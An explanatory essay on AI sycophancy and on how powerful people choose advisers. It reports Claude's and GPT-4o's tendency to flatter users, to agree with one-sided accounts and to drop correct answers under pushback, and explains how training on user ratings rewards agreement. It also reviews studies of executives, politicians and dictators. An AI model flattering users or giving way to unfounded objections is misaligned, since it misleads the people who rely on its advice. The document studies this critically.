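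People pushed back against Claude in 21% of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback, twice the 9% rate in those without it. By this measure, Claude still mostly held its position when people objected. Some of the difference may arise because the grader counted abandoning a position under challenge as sycophancy, which can only happen when someone challenges Claude.

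Anthropic names pushback as one of two reasons for the high rate in relationship advice, but the frequency of pushback explains very little of it. If pushback adds 9 points to the risk, then pushback in another 6% of conversations would raise the overall rate by about half a point, while the gap between relationships and the average was 16 points. One-sided stories are a more likely cause, because Claude heard only the user's account and often agreed outright that the partner was in the wrong.

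Earlier models changed their answers more readily and under less pressure. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites a 2024 finding that a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" could make models change their answer 46% of the time and lower their performance by 17%. This is a problem for a careful user, who may ask the question because she wants the answer checked. The paper also cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that models accept an objection more readily when it comes as a conversational reply than when they are asked to evaluate it. A user might therefore learn more by presenting her objection and the original answer as two people's opinions and asking which is better.

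Anthropic used the patterns it found to write practice conversations for training newer models. It then gave those models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one case, a user asked whether her texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when she objected, while Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed to the anxious thoughts she had described. Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between versions.

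A model that never changes its answer would not be a good adviser either, since users are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes this point in its title. A useful measure would record whether the model gives way to good objections more often than to bad ones, which a count of changed answers doesn't show.

### Changing the style or the system

A user who doesn't want to argue with a chatbot can change its manner in advance. ChatGPT's newer models let users choose a base style and tone, according to Fortune (2026), and Techzine reports that changes to these settings apply immediately to all conversations. A user who picks a warmer style because she finds it pleasant will therefore also get that style when she asks about a merger next month.

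Warmth and agreement are different, but they may be hard to separate in practice. *Sweet Talkers* reports that researchers found models trained to be warm and empathic were more sycophantic. Choosing a style from a menu is a milder change than retraining a model, so the effect may be smaller. People can also use the menu to ask for bluntness, though most participants who tried three styles in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the affirming one.

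Asking again is even easier, because chatbots usually give a slightly different reply each time. If a system approves of a bad plan in one reply out of five, and the replies are independent, someone who asks three times has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one approval. Asking three similar systems once each would have the same effect. Doing this with human advisers takes meetings and some embarrassment, which probably limits how often people do it.

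### How ratings can reward agreement

Users also influence AI systems through training, because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their replies. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which replies people will rate highly, and its predictions become the reward for further training.

Researchers recognised early that models tell users what the users seem to believe. *Sweet Talkers* credits Sharma and colleagues with the first formal measure of this tendency, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found that even a weakly expressed belief could shift a model's answer toward it. Shapira and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically how feedback can amplify the tendency. Dubois and colleagues summarise the effect as depending on the covariance between agreement and reward, meaning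 how far the two vary together.

A simplified example shows how a small preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with users in half of its replies, and raters approve of 60% of the agreeing replies and 50% of the others. If the developer trains the model to imitate only the approved replies, each round of training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.2. The model then agrees about 55% of the time after one round and about 86% after ten. Nobody in this example asked for flattery, and the raters may even have preferred the agreeing replies because they were more often correct. The training would still increase agreement when the user is wrong.

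The preference in the example is realistic in size, judging by how much higher participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated affirming replies. Parikh reports that in OLMo 3.1 32B, one of the models whose developers published each stage of training, a stated choice raised agreement by 19 points before the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and by 42 points after it. This shows that training on preferences can increase agreement, but not that users' ratings caused the increase here, because people may not have judged those pairs themselves.

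### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them, and the company withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI explained in a later post that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its early assessment, the company said each change had looked beneficial by itself. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

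OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, using their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model's behavior off, but that the company went ahead because the user tests were positive. Ordinary users preferred the flattering model, at least at first, but the experts were right to be concerned. A principal who judges an adviser by whether she liked each answer uses much the same test.

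### The return of GPT-4o

Users reacted differently a few months later. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI says some of them needed more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". One user quoted by Fortune wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

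The version the protesters wanted back was the most sycophantic of the three models that Dubois and colleagues tested, but it was not the extremely flattering update from that April, which had been withdrawn. It combined warmth, familiarity and agreement, so we can't tell from the protests which of these qualities people missed.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This suggests that few people will go out of their way for an agreeable model, though the figure understates their number because it includes users who didn't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. People also tend to stay with a service's default model.

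OpenAI says that the protesters' feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways to customize ChatGPT. A small group that cares strongly about warmth can therefore change the default for people who never asked for the change.

### Do users punish flattery?

The complaints of April 2025 show that users don't always reward agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also slightly less willing to return to a chatbot with extra sycophancy, and cared more about the quality of the model. Personal advice made up only about 6% of the conversations that Anthropic sampled. Many people pay for help with work such as programming, where a wrong answer soon becomes obvious because the code fails. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants strongly preferred the accurate adviser when they got that kind of feedback, so competition for programmers' business should favor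 accurate systems.

It is less clear that this would make the same systems candid about their users' plans. A company might choose a system because it writes good code, and its chief executive might then ask that system whether to enter a new market. Unlike faulty code, an overly encouraging answer would not fail a test. Sycophancy also varies by subject within one system, as Anthropic found for relationships and spirituality, so good performance in one area is weak evidence of good performance in another.

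Users can also complain only about what they notice. They noticed when GPT-4o praised everything, but they are less likely to notice when an assistant accepts a mistaken assumption without comment. The newer models in Parikh's study fit this pattern, since they resist obvious attempts to get agreement but still side with a user who says she has made up her mind. Complaints can also push assistants toward agreement. According to Techzine, OpenAI has been working to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", and a user who dislikes being corrected may well call the correction preachy.

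## How people in power choose advice

Almost everyone in the experiments so far was a student, an online volunteer or an ordinary user of a chatbot. A president or chief executive has more people who want to please her than they do. She can usually dismiss an adviser she dislikes, and much of the harm from her mistakes falls on other people. Researchers have studied how power affects people's use of advice by making participants in experiments feel powerful for a short time, and by surveying executives and officials who hold real power.

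### Power and the use of advice

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, first studied 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. Participants rated their own power at work, such as their authority to hire and fire, and about four coworkers per participant rated how open that person was to advice. People with more power took slightly less advice, but the simple correlation was −0.09, which could easily be chance. The relationship became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, time spent working together and whether coworkers thought the person a good leader.

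The experiments give clearer results. In one, 254 adults estimated how much money was in three jars of coins. Each then wrote about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their recent meals. They then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. Those who had written about having power moved 19% of the way toward the advice, compared with 28% for those who wrote about lacking it and 26% for those who wrote about meals. They were also more confident in their first estimates, which were no more accurate than the other groups'. The advice was always correct to the nearest dollar, so ignoring it made their final estimates less accurate than they could have been.

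In another experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees with advice of varying quality from other students. The gap in the use of advice was similar (19% against 25%). The more powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the less powerful group's by $8,748. See and colleagues conclude that power makes people less accurate, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). Their better evidence is that the less powerful group came reliably closer to the accuracy they would have reached by always averaging their own estimate with the adviser's.

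In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) asked whether people who feel powerful at least listen to experts. They used much the same writing task and described the adviser as either experienced or a top performer, or as inexperienced or average. The table gives the share of judgments in which people ignored the advice completely.

| Experiment | Group | Inexperienced or average adviser | Experienced or expert adviser |
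|---|---|---|---|
| 132 students, coins in jars | High power | 68% | 76% |
| | Low power | 23% | 9% |
| 199 students, people's weights | High power | 53% | 56% |
| | Low power | 31% | 7% |
| 202 adults, people's weights, all high power | Expected to compete with the adviser | 37% | 39% |
| | Expected to cooperate with the adviser | 36% | 15% |

People who felt powerless ignored experts much less often than novices, while people who felt powerful ignored both about equally. Tost and colleagues argue that powerful people see experts as rivals. An expert has knowledge they need, which gives the expert some power over them, and they respond by trying to show that they know better. In the second experiment in the table, people who felt powerful reported feeling more competitive when their adviser was an expert. In the last one, expecting to cooperate with an expert made them much more willing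 to use the expert's advice. Tost and colleagues suggest that advisers acknowledge a leader's knowledge before offering their own. An AI adviser might seem less of a rival than a human expert, although none of these experiments tested that.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The first is that the effects differed greatly in size, although both papers used jars of coins and had participants write a few sentences about power. Feeling powerful rather than powerless lowered the use of advice by about 0.45 standard deviations in See and colleagues' experiment and by about 1.4 in Tost and colleagues'. The second is that Francesca Gino worked on Tost and colleagues' paper. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project asked her 143 co-authors where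 the data in their joint papers came from, but it publishes their answers without checking them. See and colleagues' research, which did not involve Gino, supports a modest effect of power on the use of advice, but it did not test whether powerful people ignore experts as readily as novices.

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the adviser, and participants decided only how far to follow him. The results therefore don't show whom powerful people choose as advisers. A president could appoint her sharpest critic to look open-minded and then ignore him, or appoint a flatterer and do everything he suggests. Evidence about whom powerful people choose has to come from the choices they make at work.

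### Chief executives whose firms are doing badly

For *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (2003), McDonald and Westphal sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of 600 large American companies in January 1999. Their analysis covered 241 firms. The chief executives named the managers at other companies whose advice on strategy they had sought in the past year. They also said how often they had sought it and whether each manager was a friend or an acquaintance. McDonald and Westphal then identified which of these advisers came from the same industry as the chief executive or had a similar background, such as marketing or finance.

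Such self-reports can be unreliable, so the researchers also questioned other directors at 168 of the firms, as well as 605 of the advisers. Their answers closely matched the chief executives'. For example, advisers and chief executives agreed 94% of the time on whether they were friends.

When firms were doing relatively badly, their chief executives sought more advice from friends and people like themselves, and less from acquaintances and people unlike them. Firms whose chief executives did this were less likely to change strategy in response. Further analysis suggested that they later performed worse as a result.

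In McDonald and Westphal's explanation, failure makes a chief executive unsure of her beliefs about strategy, and people who feel unsure turn to their own group for reassurance. But the theory of reasonable selective exposure predicts that a like-minded adviser loses his advantage as a principal becomes less sure of her view. A chief executive who wants only to be right should therefore have less reason to favor such advisers when she starts to doubt her strategy.

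The survey recorded who the advisers were and how often chief executives consulted them, but not whether they agreed. The claim that friends mostly agreed is an inference from other research. A chief executive in trouble may go to friends because they will keep her problems secret, or because acquaintances have stopped returning her calls. The timing is also a problem, because the questions covered the previous twelve months and the main measure of performance dates from the end of the year before the survey, so the two seem to overlap.

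A later study found a similar pattern inside companies. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020), chief executives of firms with poor financial results consult internal advisers who are less likely to offer fresh insight. McDonald and Westphal had left out internal advice because they thought chief executives were often reluctant to ask their own directors about poor performance, since directors are supposed to monitor them and asking could make them look indecisive.

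McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting them to think outside the circle*, found that corporate governance can encourage chief executives to seek advice from people outside the firm whose perspectives differ from their own. They also report that doing so improves the firm's performance. Like the experiments on accountability, this suggests that a leader's choice of advisers depends partly on what she has to answer for, and to whom.

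### Flattery and connections at the top

Powerful people choose advisers from candidates who have already adapted to them. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, cite evidence that flattering superiors and agreeing with their opinions makes people better liked, and that people who do this tend to get better evaluations, higher pay and faster promotions. They add that these tactics may work especially well among corporate leaders. A chief executive who thinks she promotes the most capable people may therefore be promoting those who agree with her, as in Prendergast's theory of yes-men.

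Park and colleagues surveyed chief executives, other top managers and board members of American companies to study how flattery and agreement affect chief executives. Those who received more of both thought more highly of their own strategic judgment and were less likely to change strategy when the firm did badly. Causation could also run the other way, since an overconfident leader may attract flatterers or drive away everyone else. In either case, the leaders who most needed advisers to correct them tended to have advisers who agreed with them.

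The clearest evidence on power itself comes from appointments to boards. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking*, found that firms with more powerful chief executives were more likely to add directors who already had ties to the chief executive, and that such ties reduced the firm's value. Unlike the experiments, this study concerns who gets appointed, not whether anyone listens to them afterwards. But directors supervise the chief executive as well as advising her, so she may want a friend on the board mainly because he will be lenient about her pay or mistakes, and still hire a blunt consultant for advice.

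### Politicians and policy staff

Politicians and officials show some of the same biases as everyone else when they interpret evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues reported experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians' existing attitudes affected how they interpreted information about public services, and giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found confirmation bias among staff of the World Bank and the British government's development department. These staff are employed to give impartial advice based on evidence. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of their biases.

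Other experiments are more encouraging. In 2022, Nathan Lee reported on a survey in which American state and local policymakers received established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings favored the Republican position and others the Democratic one. Policymakers moved their views toward the evidence whether or not it favored their party.

In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues found that mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. The researchers also told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

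The Brazilian study is the only one of the four in which officials sought out information, and it concerned reminder letters, a policy few mayors have a political stake in opposing. It shows that officials want expert evidence, but not that they want evidence against a policy they have defended. The American policymakers did accept unwelcome evidence, but they had not asked for it. As with the fact-checking chatbots, it may be easier to persuade officials with a report from an adviser who corrects them than to get them to commission one.

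### When a ruler needs loyalty more than competence

A ruler may avoid the best adviser because of the risk of betrayal, rather than for comfort. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a 2011 paper, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a dictator choosing a vizier, or chief adviser. A competent vizier understands threats to the dictator better than a mediocre one. That understanding also lets him judge which plots against her are likely to succeed, and so when he would gain by betraying her.

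In a simplified example, plotters invite the vizier to join them, and no plot can succeed without him. With his help, half of all plots have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. He gains 10 if he joins a plot that succeeds and loses 10 if he joins one that fails.

A mediocre vizier cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so he gives every plot a 45% chance of success. He would lose 1 on average by joining (0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10), so he stays loyal. A competent vizier recognises the strong plots and joins them, because he can expect to gain 6 from each. A dictator who hires him will lose power in 40% of plots (0.5 × 0.8). She should choose the mediocre vizier unless the competent one's advice is worth that risk.

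Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak and vulnerable ones, sacrifice competence for loyalty. In their model this is sensible for the dictator, although it may be a disaster for the country.

Loyalty is different from agreement, because a loyal minister may tell a ruler in private that her plan will fail. But the ruler can't observe loyalty directly, so a minister who wants to seem loyal has a reason to agree with her, and one who often objects may look like a future traitor. A ruler who chooses advisers only for her own safety could end up with the same ones as a ruler who likes flattery.

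Companies show a milder version of the same preference. In *Protecting Your Friends*, Hadlock, Huang and colleagues studied division managers. Those connected to the chief executive were much more likely than others to be promoted and less likely to leave the firm. Their departures were unrelated to their divisions' performance, yet they were relatively poor at rescuing a division in serious trouble. They seemed better protected in firms with weaker governance.

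An AI adviser might free a ruler from this trade-off, since it can't take her office or accept a post from her enemies. But she may suspect that the company that trained it or a foreign government could turn it against her. She might then prefer a weaker system she controls to a stronger one she doesn't, and so face the same trade-off again. She would learn very little about who controls the system by testing whether it agrees with her.

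### AI advisers and better moral views

Some writers on the long-term future hope that AI advisers will correct powerful people's values as well as their plans. If AI systems become much better than humans at moral reasoning, a leader could ask one which futures are best and then pursue them. *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, presents this hope mainly to question it. It is the essay that deals most directly with AI advice in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series from the research organization Forethought. In the strongest version of the hope, even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and come to want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

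The hope has some basis. People who disagree about euthanasia, for example, may really disagree about what would happen if it were legal. Other moral disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. AI systems seem well suited to correcting both kinds of mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that philosophy makes slow progress because human brains are bad at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human.

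Good advice will improve a leader's values only if she asks for it, chooses an adviser who is free to tell her that her values are mistaken, and acts on what she hears. The essay gives reasons to doubt that each of these conditions will be met.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether leaders would ask for ethical advice. They suspect that most people today would find open-ended reflection about what is good confusing or senseless, would expect it to leave their views unchanged, or would dislike the person they might become. In their example, you are buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince you to spend the money on someone else, and still not want to follow that advice. A leader who is simply self-interested would ask an AI system how to get more of what she wants.

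The essay comes closest to the evidence on selective exposure in its doubts about which adviser someone would choose. People might accept only advice that takes some of their beliefs for granted, such as a religion, environmentalism or an overriding concern for biological humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to politicians, who pick advisers with broadly the same worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether the politicians' own values are "fundamentally off-base". They also expect people to have a choice of AI advisers with different training and personalities, so people who now hold similar views could end up with very different ones.

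The comparison with politicians comes without data. It is plausible, but it doesn't show that politicians dislike correction. Voters may have elected a politician for her worldview, and an adviser who shares her aims can usually serve her better, as in Letterie and Swank's model. But even if a leader has good reasons for hiring like-minded advisers, the premise still fails, because they will never tell her that her aims are wrong.

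Moral questions also lack the feedback that led Jaquiery and Yeung's participants to choose the accurate adviser, because no later event will show a leader that her moral view was wrong. They involve people's values too, and in the meta-analysis, people preferred agreement more strongly when their values were involved.

It is unclear what it would mean for an adviser to correct someone about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two possibilities. The first is that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. They expect such truths to strike most people as very strange or even alien, so an adviser who stated them would be hard to like. The second is that what is right for a person depends on her own values, or on what she would value after reflecting in the way she prefers. An adviser could then correct her by her own standards, but two leaders who chose honest advisers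 might still reach opposite conclusions.

Whether a leader would act on moral advice depends partly on whether sincerely believing something is wrong already gives a person some motivation to avoid it, as some philosophers think. If they are right, a leader who would rather not change has a reason to avoid an adviser who might convince her. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that something like this may explain why people dislike lectures about giving to charity. If those philosophers are wrong, she can listen without risk to her plans, but she may agree with all of the advice and do nothing. So whatever makes moral advice more effective may also make a reluctant leader less willing to seek it.

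A person in power may also fail to see the force of the arguments. An argument that would persuade her after a million years of reflection might not persuade her in an afternoon, just as it would be hard to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this would often stop people from changing their minds unless they already wanted to defer to their wiser selves. In See and colleagues' study, participants who felt powerful moved only a fifth of the way to the correct answer, even on a question as simple as one about coins in a jar.

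A good future may be possible even if some leaders don't choose advisers who correct them. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a future in which only a small minority comes to hold the right moral view and then bargains with everyone else. For example, most people might want a pleasant, familiar society in our own galaxy, while the minority cares mainly about the other galaxies, so both could get nearly everything they want. But this depends on the minority having something to trade. If one ruler holds all the power, the outcome depends on which adviser she chooses.

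A leader could also accept correction about facts while keeping her values. An adviser that shared her aims and told her candidly whether her policies served them would settle many disagreements like those over euthanasia. This hope is more modest, but the evidence supports it better, since the policymakers in Lee's study changed their views when experts contradicted them.

Developers may partly decide how readily an AI adviser agrees with its user before any leader chooses one. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill contrasts a hammer, which extends its user's will, with an AI system whose goals are entirely its own. He thinks the interesting debate is about where AI should be between these extremes. If every available system were willing to question its user's values, an ordinary user would have trouble finding one that only affirmed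 them. The head of a government or an AI company would have less trouble, because she could have one built.
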